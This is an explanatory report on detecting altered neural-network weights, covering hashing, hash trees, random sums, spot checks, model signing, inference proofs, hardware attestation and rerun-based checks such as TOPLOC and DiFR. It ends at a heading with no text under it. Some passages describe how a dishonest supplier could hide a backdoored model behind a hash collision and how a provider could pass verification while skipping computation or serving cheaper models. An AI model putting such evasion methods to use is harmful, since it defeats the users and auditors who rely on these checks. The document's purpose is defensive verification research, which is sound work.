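# Detecting Changed Parameters in Neural Networks, from a Single Weight to the Whole Model

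## What it means to detect a changed parameter

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. After that the numbers normally stay fixed, and whoever runs the network expects them to be the ones its makers tested. But a memory fault can flip a stored bit, an attacker can rewrite some values so that the network misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses, and a hosting company can save money by serving a compressed version without telling users. Detecting a changed parameter means working out, from the available evidence, whether the numbers in use still match the approved ones.

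Whether a model's weights have changed can already matter legally. California's 2025 act on frontier AI, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Developers must report unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights to the state as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury.

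### From stored digits to an output

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, usually with a bias parameter, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) writes a layer as h₁ = φ(w₁x + b₁), where x is the input, w₁ contains the weights, b₁ contains the biases and φ is the function. The result h₁ becomes the input to the next layer, and so on to the last.

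The last layer produces raw scores called logits, one for each possible output, such as a category in an image classifier or the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers, so logits of 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The logarithm of one of these probabilities is called a log probability. A classifier outputs the category with the highest logit, while a language model usually draws its next token at random according to the probabilities.

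Computers store each parameter as a row of bits, digits that are either 0 or 1. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. A sign bit marks the number as positive or negative, exponent bits set its order of magnitude, and fraction bits give its precise value. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lists the layouts of the three floating-point formats below. The 8-bit integer works differently.

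| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 1 | 8 | 23 | about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 1 | 5 | 10 | ±65,504 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 1 | 8 | 7 | about ±3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| INT8 (8-bit integer) | 1 | none | none | −128 to 127, times a scale |

BF16 is the most common format for training language models, according to *ZipCCL* (2026). A BF16 number has the value (−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + f/128), where s is the sign bit and e and f are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. For example, the weight 0.0234375, which is 1.5 × 2⁻⁶, is stored as sign 0, exponent 01111001 (121) and fraction 1000000 (64). A bit flip changes one of these bits, and its effect depends heavily on which one. Flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.02356, flipping the sign bit gives −0.0234375, and flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight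 by 2¹²⁸, to about 8 × 10³⁶.

That last case is typical of real models. *From Quarter to All* (2025) examined FP16 weights in four language models and found virtually none with a magnitude of 2 or more, so the top exponent bit is almost always 0. Flipping it therefore nearly always increases the weight's magnitude.

An 8-bit integer format cannot produce changes that large. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes a common scheme that divides the largest weight in a block by 127 to get a scale, then stores every weight in the block as a whole number of scale steps. If the largest weight is 0.254, the scale is 0.002, and 0.0234375 becomes the integer 12, which the network reads back as 0.024. Flipping the sign bit subtracts 128 steps and yields −0.232. This is a big change for this weight, but the new value is still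 within the block's range.

Limited precision also means that an attempted change may leave a parameter's stored bits the same, in which case the parameter does not count as changed here. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that BF16 has gaps between neighbouring values, so a training update smaller than 1/512 of a weight rounds away. An update of 0.00001 cannot alter any weight larger than about 0.004.

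### Two verdicts and two errors

Detecting a changed parameter means deciding whether the deployed model, the copy that is running, is identical to the reference model, the trusted original. An exact check compares the two models' stored parameters, or cryptographic hashes of them (short digests that no one can feasibly match with a different file). A behavioural check compares only the models' outputs.

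A check can raise a false alarm, reporting a change where there is none, or miss a change that is there. Behavioural checks face a trade-off between these errors because a model's outputs vary even when its parameters don't change. Some of this variation is deliberate, since language models draw tokens at random, and the rest comes from rounding. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16. Adding 65504 and −65504 and then adding 1 gives 1, but adding −65504 and 1 first and then adding 65504 gives 0, because −65503 has no exact FP16 representation and rounds to −65504. Different chips add in different orders, so a correct rerun of the same model may not match bit for bit. The variation that an unchanged model shows between identical requests is its noise floor.

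A behavioural check therefore reduces the comparison to a score, with higher meaning more different, and raises an alarm above some threshold. Setting the threshold requires knowing what scores an unchanged model produces. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes two ways to estimate them. A tester who can sample freely from the reference model can draw both sets of outputs from it, compute the score, and repeat many times. Otherwise, the tester can pool the outputs of both models, split them at random into two groups, compute the score, and repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these simulated scores that equal or exceed the score from the actual comparison, and a small p-value counts as evidence of change. Raising an alarm when the p-value is below 0.01 produces false alarms in about 1% of tests on an unchanged model, or about 88 a year for an hourly check.

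Researchers often summarise a detector's performance over all thresholds with the AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of real changes the detector catches against the share of unchanged cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three comparisons of a model with itself score 1, 2 and 4, and three comparisons with an altered copy score 3, 5 and 6. The altered copy scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.89. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) compute AUCs this way in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, using 1,000 comparisons of each model with itself and 1,000 with each altered variant. A detector with a high AUC can still miss many changes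 at the low false-alarm rate that a practical monitor needs.

The two kinds of check also define "changed" differently. Chauvin and colleagues count two services as equivalent if and only if they have the same distribution of responses to every prompt. They do not try to distinguish altered weights from new software, different chips or a rewritten hidden instruction. An alarm from such a test is therefore evidence that something in the system has changed, but not necessarily the parameters.

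### What the checker can reach

Reading the file is the most direct kind of access. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* documents the safetensors format, which many models use. A header gives the number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the raw bytes. Anyone with this file and the reference can compare them number by number and find the parameter that differs.

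Before a network can run, the machine copies its weights from the file on disk into working memory, often the memory of a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large networks). The network then computes with the copy in memory. A bit flip there leaves the file unchanged, so a check of the file will pass even though the deployed model is using a wrong number. Detecting the flip requires reading the memory the model is running from, which requires access to the machine and trust in the program that reads it.

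Often an outsider can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, not read its parameters. In the case that He and colleagues consider, the outsider is a customer who uploads a model to a cloud company and keeps the original as a reference. Asking the company for a hash of the deployed model does not help if the company is the suspect, because it can hash the original file and serve a different model.

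Some services return only text in response to a query, while others can also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which carry much more information per request. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log probabilities on request. The choice of test also depends on what the tester has locally. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts a test that needs only samples of text from both models with one that checks how highly the reference model ranks each token the service produced. The ranking test needs the reference model's logits, so samples of its past answers would not be enough.

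Sometimes no reference exists, for instance when a person downloads a model of unknown history. The checker must then look for signs of tampering in the model alone. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) looks for abnormal weights in the last layer of a classifier, on the reasoning that planting a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) tends to increase the parameters for the category the attacker wants. Such a method can flag a model as suspicious, but it cannot detect that a weight has changed slightly from one ordinary value to another.

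### Four measures of the size of a change

A change to a network's parameters can be large in at least four ways, so it is ambiguous to say that large changes are easier to detect than small ones. The first measure of size is the number of parameters that differ, written k below. The second is how far the parameters moved. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, put all the parameters into a single vector θ and measure the length of the difference between the old and new vectors. With the usual Euclidean length, this is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The third measure is the number of bits that differ, and the fourth is the change in the network's outputs.

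A network with three weights is enough to show how these differ. Its input is a single number x. One hidden unit computes h = max(0, w₁x), the logit for answer A is w₂h, and the logit for answer B is w₃h. The reference weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) are (1, 2, 1) in BF16, so the input x = 1 gives logits of 2 for A and 1 for B, and the network answers A.

| New weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) | Parameters changed | Distance moved | Bits changed | Logits at x = 1 | Answer |
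|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 17 | 2 and 1 | A |
| (1, 2, 2.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 2 and 2.5 | B |
| (1, −2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 and 1 | B |
| (1, 1.9921875, 1) | 1 | 0.0078 | 15 | 1.992 and 1 | A |

Doubling w₁ and halving the other two weights changes every parameter and 17 of the 48 bits, but the outputs stay the same for every possible input, so no query can reveal the change. Moving w₃ alone by the same distance, 1.5, changes the answer. Flipping one sign bit also changes the answer, but lowering a weight from 2 to the next BF16 value barely shifts a logit, even though it changes 15 of the weight's 16 bits, just as going from 2000 to 1999 changes every digit.

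Large models also allow harmless changes like this rescaling. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reorders the hidden units of a language model and rescales them by powers of two, adjusting the connected weights to match. The stored parameters change, but the model still computes the same function.

The output measure depends on the inputs and on which outputs the tester compares. With x = −1, the hidden unit gives 0, and all five versions of the toy network, including the reference, return logits of 0 and 0. The 0.0078 step at x = 1 shows up in the logits but not in the answers. For language models, Chauvin and colleagues repeat one prompt many times, average the log probability of each candidate first token, and take the mean absolute difference between the two models' averages.

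### Wholesale changes, and a model of 8 billion parameters

Most deliberate changes alter many parameters together. The common ones are these:

- Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and lets every parameter move.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, as *Learning from Mutants* (2026) describes.
- Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero.
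- Quantisation stores the weights in a coarser format, such as INT8 in place of BF16.
- Replacement swaps in another model altogether, typically a cheaper one.

With LoRA, the number of changed parameters depends on how the update is stored. A square block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights contains nearly 16.8 million numbers, and a rank-16 adapter for it trains two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total. Keeping the adapter in a separate file changes none of the original parameters. Multiplying the two matrices and adding the product to the block can change nearly all 16.8 million, but the model behaves almost identically in both cases.

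A model with 8 billion parameters in a 16-bit format, about the size of the openly available Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B, takes up 16 gigabytes, or 128 billion bits. Suppose k of its parameters differ from the reference. When k = 1, the change may be a single flipped bit, which may shift the weight by a fraction of a percent or multiply it by 2¹²⁸. When k is 8 billion, even a root-mean-square change of only 0.0001 per weight gives a total distance of about 9, some 190 times the distance from flipping the sign of a single weight of 0.0234.

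The number of changed parameters, k, varies widely in ordinary training. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares published models with their starting points and counts a BF16 weight as changed only if its stored bits differ. Fine-tuning on worked examples left 0.6% of the weights unchanged in one model built on Qwen3-8B-Base. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, left 79.9% unchanged in another model built on the same base. For a model of exactly 8 billion parameters, k would be about 7.95 billion in the first case and 1.6 billion in the second.

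## What exact checks guarantee

When an exact check compares cryptographic hashes, the size of a change does not affect whether the check detects it. Size does matter if the checker reads only some of the weights or accepts answers that differ from the reference by rounding error.

### Hashing the whole file

Take the model with 8 billion parameters, stored as a 16-gigabyte file of BF16 weights. SHA-256, a hash function that the US standards agency NIST publishes, processes it as follows:

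1. It appends a 1 bit, some zeros and the file's length, so that the total comes to a whole number of 64-byte blocks. This file gives about 250 million blocks, with 32 weights in each.
2. It sets up an internal state of 256 bits, with starting values that the standard fixes.
3. It mixes the blocks into the state one after another, using 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations for each.
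4. It outputs the state after the last block as the hash, normally as 64 hexadecimal digits.

The checker compares these digits with the hash of the approved file. A processor core with built-in SHA instructions can hash one or two gigabytes a second, so hashing the file takes around ten seconds.

Suppose one bit has flipped in a weight halfway through the file. The hash state matches the original file's for the first 125 million blocks. The altered block then changes the state to an unrelated value, which carries through every later block, so the final hash differs from the reference in about half of its bits. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, as more than two decades of failed attacks suggest, the chance that the two hashes match is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

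That figure is the same for every k, because it applies to any two different files, whether they differ in one weight or 8 billion. It doesn't depend on how far the weights moved or whether the outputs changed, so a hash also detects the rescaling of hidden units that no query can reveal. But a mismatch doesn't show how much changed, because one flipped fraction bit and a completely different model both produce 64 digits unrelated to the original hash.

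### What an attacker would have to do

An attacker can look for a change that keeps the hash the same. How hard this is depends on who made the reference.

If an honest developer published the approved file, the attacker needs a *second preimage*, a different file with the same hash. Trying files at random takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed in 2005 that finding a second preimage takes less work when the file is long. For a file of 250 million blocks, their method reduces the work to roughly 2²²⁹, which is still infeasible.

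An attacker who made the reference needs only a *collision*, which is any two files with the same hash. A dishonest supplier could prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same hash, submit the clean one for approval and deploy the other. To search for a match, the supplier can generate many versions of each file by varying the last bits of millions of weights, without hurting either model. Finding a collision takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because each new file can match any earlier one. A billion machines each trying a trillion files a second would still need about 11 billion years.

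The difference between the two attacks matters in practice for older hash functions. Researchers have been producing MD5 collisions since 2004, and a laptop can now find one in seconds, but nobody has a practical way to find a second preimage. An MD5 hash would therefore still reveal tampering with an honest developer's file, but it would not protect against a dishonest supplier.

Two attacks on cryptography that AI systems found in July 2026 don't affect model-signing tools, which use SHA-256 or BLAKE2 for hashing and established signature schemes such as ECDSA. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both results. One seriously weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and the other improves an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard cipher. Neither HAWK nor AES is a hash function, and Anthropic says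 that no production system is affected. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptography blog, treats the two as separate results of very different quality.

In the same month, The Hacker News (2026) reported on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks on which five AI models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve full-strength ones. These results are a good reason to design signing formats that let users replace an algorithm quickly. The signature deserves at least as much attention as the hash, because an attacker who could forge a publisher's signature could sign the hash of the altered file without finding a collision.

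### Locating the change

A hash of the whole file shows that something differs but not where. A hash tree, or Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, can show which blocks of the file differ. To build one, a program splits the file into blocks of 4,096 bytes, each holding 2,048 weights, and hashes every block. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash, the root, remains. The example model has about 3.9 million blocks, so the tree has 22 levels above them.

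If two models have the same root hash, they are identical, with the same confidence as before. If the roots differ, the checker compares the two hashes just below the root, follows the branch that differs, and repeats this at each level. With one changed parameter, this takes 22 steps and ends at a single block of 2,048 weights, which the checker compares directly to find the changed one. With k changed parameters, the search follows at most k branches. After full fine-tuning, nearly every branch differs, so the tree saves no work over comparing the files directly.

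The tree also lets someone who holds only the 32-byte root check a single block. A server can send the block with the 22 neighbouring hashes on its path, which total 704 bytes, and the recipient can recompute the root from them. If the result matches the root they hold, the block belongs to the approved model.

### A secret random sum

There is another exact check, simple enough to prove correct in a few lines. Read the 16 bits of each weight as a whole number wᵢ between 0 and 65,535. Pick a prime p larger than that, and for each weight pick a secret random number rᵢ between 0 and p − 1. Then store

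S = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + r_N w_N (mod p),

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Whole numbers with this arithmetic form a finite field, in which every number except zero has an inverse.

Suppose some weights change by amounts d₁, d₂, …, with at least one dⱼ nonzero. The sum stays the same only if r₁d₁ + r₂d₂ + … equals 0 (mod p). For any fixed values of the other random numbers, exactly one of the p possible values of rⱼ makes this total zero, because dⱼ has an inverse mod p. The check therefore misses the change with probability 1/p, whatever the change is and however many weights it involves. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is about 4 in 10¹⁹.

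A small example shows why the random numbers must stay secret. Suppose the weights are 3, 5 and 7, the secret numbers are 4, 9 and 2, and p = 11. The weighted sum is 12 + 45 + 14 = 71, which has remainder 5 when divided by 11. Raising the middle weight to 6 makes the sum 80, with remainder 3, so the check detects the change. But someone who knows the secret numbers can raise the first weight by 1 and the second by 2. This adds 4 + 18 = 22 to the original sum, and because 22 is a multiple of 11, the remainder is still 5. The guarantee therefore covers only changes made without knowledge of the secret numbers, which includes all accidental changes.

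Storing 8 billion secrets would take more room than the model. The check can instead use the powers r, r², r³ and so on of a single secret. The difference between the two sums is then a polynomial in r of degree at most 8 billion, which has at most 8 billion roots, so the chance of missing a change rises to at most 8 × 10⁹/p, or about 3.5 in a billion. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a system for proving which model produced an answer. Using powers of one secret would reduce that system's security by about 2.6 bits for a group of seven numbers, so it draws a separate random number for each. Checks of running memory often use sums that need much less computation and use no secret, but their guarantees are weaker.

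### Reading only some of the weights

Hashes and random sums have to take in every weight. A checker in a hurry might read a random sample and compare it with the reference. If k of N parameters have changed, one random read misses the change with probability 1 − k/N. If the reads are independent, s of them all miss with probability (1 − k/N)ˢ, so

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − k/N)ˢ.

A checker who never reads the same weight twice is slightly more likely to detect a change. For k = 1, the chance of detection is then exactly s/N. The table applies this to a model with 8 billion parameters.

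| Changed parameters (k) | Share of the model | Detection with 460 reads | Detection with 1 million reads | Reads for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 8 billion | 0.000006% | 0.0125% | 7.92 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 0.006% | 11.8% | 36.8 million |
| 1 million | 0.0125% | 5.6% | nearly 100% | 36,800 |
| 80 million | 1% | 99% | nearly 100% | 459 |
| 1.6 billion | 20% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 21 |

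The number of reads needed depends heavily on k, the number of changed weights, but not on how far each weight moved. Twenty-one random reads would expose the reinforcement-learning run that altered a fifth of its model's weights, even though many of those weights moved by a single BF16 step. Reliably finding one flipped bit by sampling would require reading nearly every weight.

Reading whole blocks reduces the number of requests but not the amount of data. If 1,000 changes fall in 1,000 different blocks, the checker must read about 18,000 blocks for 99% detection, and these again contain 36.8 million weights. If all 1,000 changes are in one block, the checker must read 99% of the model, as in the top row of the table.

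The method comes from research on cloud storage. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007), by Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues, describes how a client can check that a server still has a file without downloading it. Before uploading the file, the client uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block. Later the client names some random blocks, and the server returns one value combining those blocks and another combining their tags. The 460 figure also comes from this paper, and is the number of blocks the client must check to have a 99% chance of noticing that the server has lost 1% of the file.

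*PORs: Proofs of Retrievability for Large Files* (Ari Juels and Burton Kaliski, 2007) addresses the remaining problem of small losses. In its scheme, the client first adds redundancy with an error-correcting code. A common code stores 223 bytes as 255 and can repair up to 16 wrong bytes. The client then encrypts and shuffles the result, and hides random check values in it. The code can repair a small amount of damage. Because the server doesn't know which bytes were encoded together, it has to damage much of the file to cause a lasting loss, and a modest number of spot checks will then probably find some of the damage.

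Encoding a neural network's weights assures the owner that the approved weights can be recovered. But the network computes with the plain weights, not the encoded ones, so a wrong number in the running copy can cause damage without ever being checked against the code.

Codes can also make a small change easy to find. Solberg's system encodes each column of 2²³ weights as 2²⁴ symbols, any half of which determine the whole column. If two columns differ in even one weight, their encodings must differ in more than half of their symbols, because otherwise the half they share would make the columns identical. Checking thirty random symbols would therefore miss the change less than once in a billion times. However, somebody has to encode the entire column, and the checker needs evidence that the encoding is genuine. Proof systems include a separate test for this.

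### What a matching hash leaves open

A match shows that the bytes someone hashed are the approved bytes. Several things can still be wrong:

- The approved model may be bad. If the developer's training data planted a backdoor, the backdoored file will match its own hash forever. HiddenLayer, a security company involved in model signing, takes up the question of whether signed models still need scanning. They do, because a signature protects whatever the signer happened to have.
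- The running copy may differ from the file, for instance after a bit flip in memory.
- The reported hash may be a lie. A client can prevent a remote company from reusing an old answer by asking it to hash the file together with a fresh random number. But this shows only that the company has the approved file, not that it is using it.
- The rest of the system may have changed. Inference software, hidden prompts and sampling settings all affect the outputs, and a hash of the weights covers none of them.

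### Mismatches that do no harm

A file's hash can also change when the values of the weights do not. Splitting one file into four shards gives four new hashes for the same weights. Saving a model in a new format or editing a comment in a file's header also changes the hash. So does converting BF16 weights to FP32, which adds 16 zero bits to each number without changing its value. Converting FP32 weights to BF16 does change the model, because it rounds most of them.

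A checker can avoid most of these alarms by putting the blocks of weights in a fixed order and hashing each one's name, shape, number type and raw values, instead of hashing the file. Sharding and header edits then don't change the hashes. For a lossy conversion, the checker can repeat the conversion from the approved original and compare the hashes of the results, provided the conversion program always gives the same output. Solberg uses this method with a published program that turns a BF16 model into 8-bit integers. Anyone with the original can run the program and recompute the root of the hash tree.

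### Model signing in practice

A hash is useful only if the user has the right reference hash, and a digital signature ties that hash to a publisher. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), built by people at Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and other organizations. According to OpenSSF, the tool's format lists the hash of every file in a model, including weights, configuration and tokenizer files, and puts one signature over the whole list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool supports SHA-256 and BLAKE2 and can hash large files in shards.

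To verify a model, the tool hashes the files again, compares the hashes with the list and checks the signature. Publishers can sign with their own keys or certificates, or with Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity such as an email account. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person verifying has to state which identity they expect. This step is easy to overlook, but without it a valid signature proves only that some account signed the file.

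Adoption is at an early stage. NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its catalogue this way, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format. Google (2025) planned to build signing into upload pages and machine-learning frameworks so that developers would not have to change their training code. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, still labelled the package "alpha", an early stage of development.

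An Internet Engineering Task Force draft by Sharif would extend signatures to individual answers, linking each one to a model version. The service itself would make that link, and Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party the client suspects. The receipt would help settle a later dispute about what a company claimed and would expose tampering on the way to the client, but it can't show that the claim was true.

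### Proving which weights produced an answer

A service can use a cryptographic proof to show that an answer came from particular weights. It publishes a commitment to the weights, such as the root of a hash tree, and sends with each answer a proof that those weights produce that answer from the given prompt. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the main motive is to let an auditor or user tell whether the running model is the one that outsiders evaluated.

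Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, which can also be checked with a random sum. Suppose a service claims that A times B equals C. Rūsiņš Freivalds observed in the 1970s that a checker can pick a random vector r and compare Cr with A(Br), which takes far less computation than multiplying A by B. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results match with probability at most 1/p, for the same reason as before.

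This check still requires the matrices themselves, but the *sumcheck* protocol, which most recent systems use, does not. It reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value that depends on all the weights. In each round, the service sends a short polynomial, the client replies with a random number, and the number of terms in the sum halves. The service then proves the final value against its commitment. Lookup tables handle the steps that aren't sums, such as softmax. In practice, a hash of the messages so far supplies the random numbers, so the client doesn't have to take part. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

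zkLLM (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) brought such proofs to language models with 13 billion parameters. Later papers have exaggerated its cost. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate, and *DiFR* repeats both figures, with the 23 days assigned to the commitment and the 18 to proving. They multiply zkLLM's 986 and 803 seconds by the number of tokens. But Solberg lists the 803 seconds as the time for 2,048 tokens together, and the 986 seconds as a one-off cost of committing to the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) points the same way: it ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model and measured 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to verify. The realistic figure for a 2,000-token answer is about 13 minutes. One pass over the finished text is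 enough, because the prover already knows every token.

The computation needed for these proofs has fallen quickly since. The table compares zkLLM with DeepProve, Solberg's Sable, and FlashProve. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed DeepProve on ordinary processors, and Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
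| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | one A100 GPU | 803 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 × 1,024 | one H100 GPU | 223 s |

These systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows its 1,024-token window, though it keeps the weights secret. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random sampling and the point where it stops. Proving a reply takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and a client could reconstruct the model after about 19,000 proofs, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

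The proof is exact about the committed weights, however small the change. The chance that a false proof passes is around 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, regardless of k. Solberg tested a small model and confirmed that the verifier rejects a proof made with different weights. This guarantee has two qualifications.

One limitation is that the commitment covers 8-bit integers, since these proofs need arithmetic without floating-point rounding. Flipping the last fraction bit of a BF16 weight will often leave the rounded integer, and so the commitment, unchanged. This is harmless if the service runs the integer version, but that version is a slightly different model. Its top-ranked token matches the BF16 model's at 86.3% of positions, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the BF16 model.

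A proof also checks only the answer, not the machine that produced it, so it catches every change that alters that answer and no others. If a bit flips in the running copy but the service gives the same answer it would have given anyway, the service can still produce a valid proof from the approved weights. Song states this about FlashProve-Next, whose proofs show that the provider holds a correct computation but not which chip performed it.

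Proofs take less computation if they check only a sample of the work, and the spot-check formula then applies again. FlashProve-Next lets the provider keep its normal floating-point software and checks random pieces of the computation, each to within a rounding tolerance. Its default detection threshold is half of the computation, so a provider could skip just under half on every request and always pass. At that threshold, guarding against a provider who makes 2⁶⁴ attempts takes 315 samples. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. A provider who altered one layer out of 64 would be well under either threshold.

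*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers instead, but reports only one run on a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. If each proof covered ten of those layers, it would miss a change confined to one layer seven times in eight. A client who checked 35 answers, with the layers chosen at random again for each, would catch the change with 99% probability.

### Trusting the chip

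Hardware attestation replaces the mathematics with a trusted chip that holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software being loaded and signs the hash with this key, producing a signature which the client checks against the manufacturer's certificate. If that software loads only weights with the correct hash, the client has good evidence that the server started with the approved model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes such servers, which also keep user data and model weights encrypted outside the protected area.

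Attestation at loading catches a single changed bit as surely as any hash, and the network can then run in its normal number format without computing a proof for each answer. After that, the guarantee depends on the hardware keeping intruders out and on the memory staying intact, because a measurement taken at startup can't show a bit that flips later. Song adds that the client must trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that the scheme ties the service to particular chips. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's own description of its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. The company hosting the hardware is well placed to attempt such an attack, so attestation gives more assurance against a remote intruder than against a dishonest host.

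### Allowing for rounding

In the schemes that need the least computation, a checker with a copy of the weights reruns the model and accepts small numerical differences. The checker can run the whole finished answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token.

In TOPLOC, the service records internal values of the model as evidence. After every 32 new tokens, it takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and packs them into 258 bytes as polynomial coefficients. Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding disturbs them least. The checker recomputes the values and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, or if the mantissas of the rest differ by more than 10 steps on average or 8 at the median. Recording takes 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation took 81 milliseconds in their test.

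Honest reruns on different chips and software produced at most 28 exponent mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and substituting another model at least 125. The paper bases its claim of 100% accuracy on this gap, and the claim holds only for changes of that size. A BF16 fraction has 128 steps, so a change that scaled all the recorded values up by 3% would move each fraction by fewer than 8 steps and usually pass the check. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning updates are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit floating-point inference comes close to the range of honest reruns. Most changes to a single weight would presumably fall within that range.

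TOPLOC also fails to detect a service that writes the answer with a model that needs less compute, then runs the real model over the text and records genuine internal values. *DiFR* proposes a method called Token-DiFR that detects this by checking the random choice of each token. Many inference programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. If the service and the checker share the seed for these random numbers, they should nearly always choose the same token. Suppose the logits for two tokens are 2.0 and 1.9 and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the service should choose the second token. If it reports the first, the checker records a gap of 0.1. The test score is the average gap over many tokens.

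The evidence is the text itself, so the service computes and sends nothing extra, and the checker runs one pass through the model. In the experiments, honest services matched the checker on over 98% of tokens. Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit quantisation from the noise of honest services almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache (the stored intermediate results that speed up generation) took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

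The method cannot detect a change that never alters which token is selected, and rare alterations must be distinguished from the roughly 2% of tokens on which honest services already disagree. The checker also decides how much noise to tolerate. *DiFR* suggests a simple rule of accepting variation up to the effect of an 8-bit cache, so any weight change with a smaller effect would pass by design. The experiments don't establish a detection limit in terms of k, because none of them altered a chosen number of weights.

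A variant called Activation-DiFR needs far less text. The service multiplies its internal values by a shared random matrix and sends the few resulting numbers, which work like a random sum with a tolerance for rounding. This method detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but it doesn't check how the service chose those tokens.

Clients can try Token-DiFR without a shared seed by setting the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness from sampling. A dishonest service could then use the approved weights for temperature-0 requests and cheaper ones for all other requests.

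## What theory says about detecting a change from outputs

Some parameter changes have no effect on a network's outputs, so no behavioural check can detect them. For the rest, theory gives the distance the parameters must move before a label can change and the number of queries the best possible test needs.

### Changes that no query can reveal

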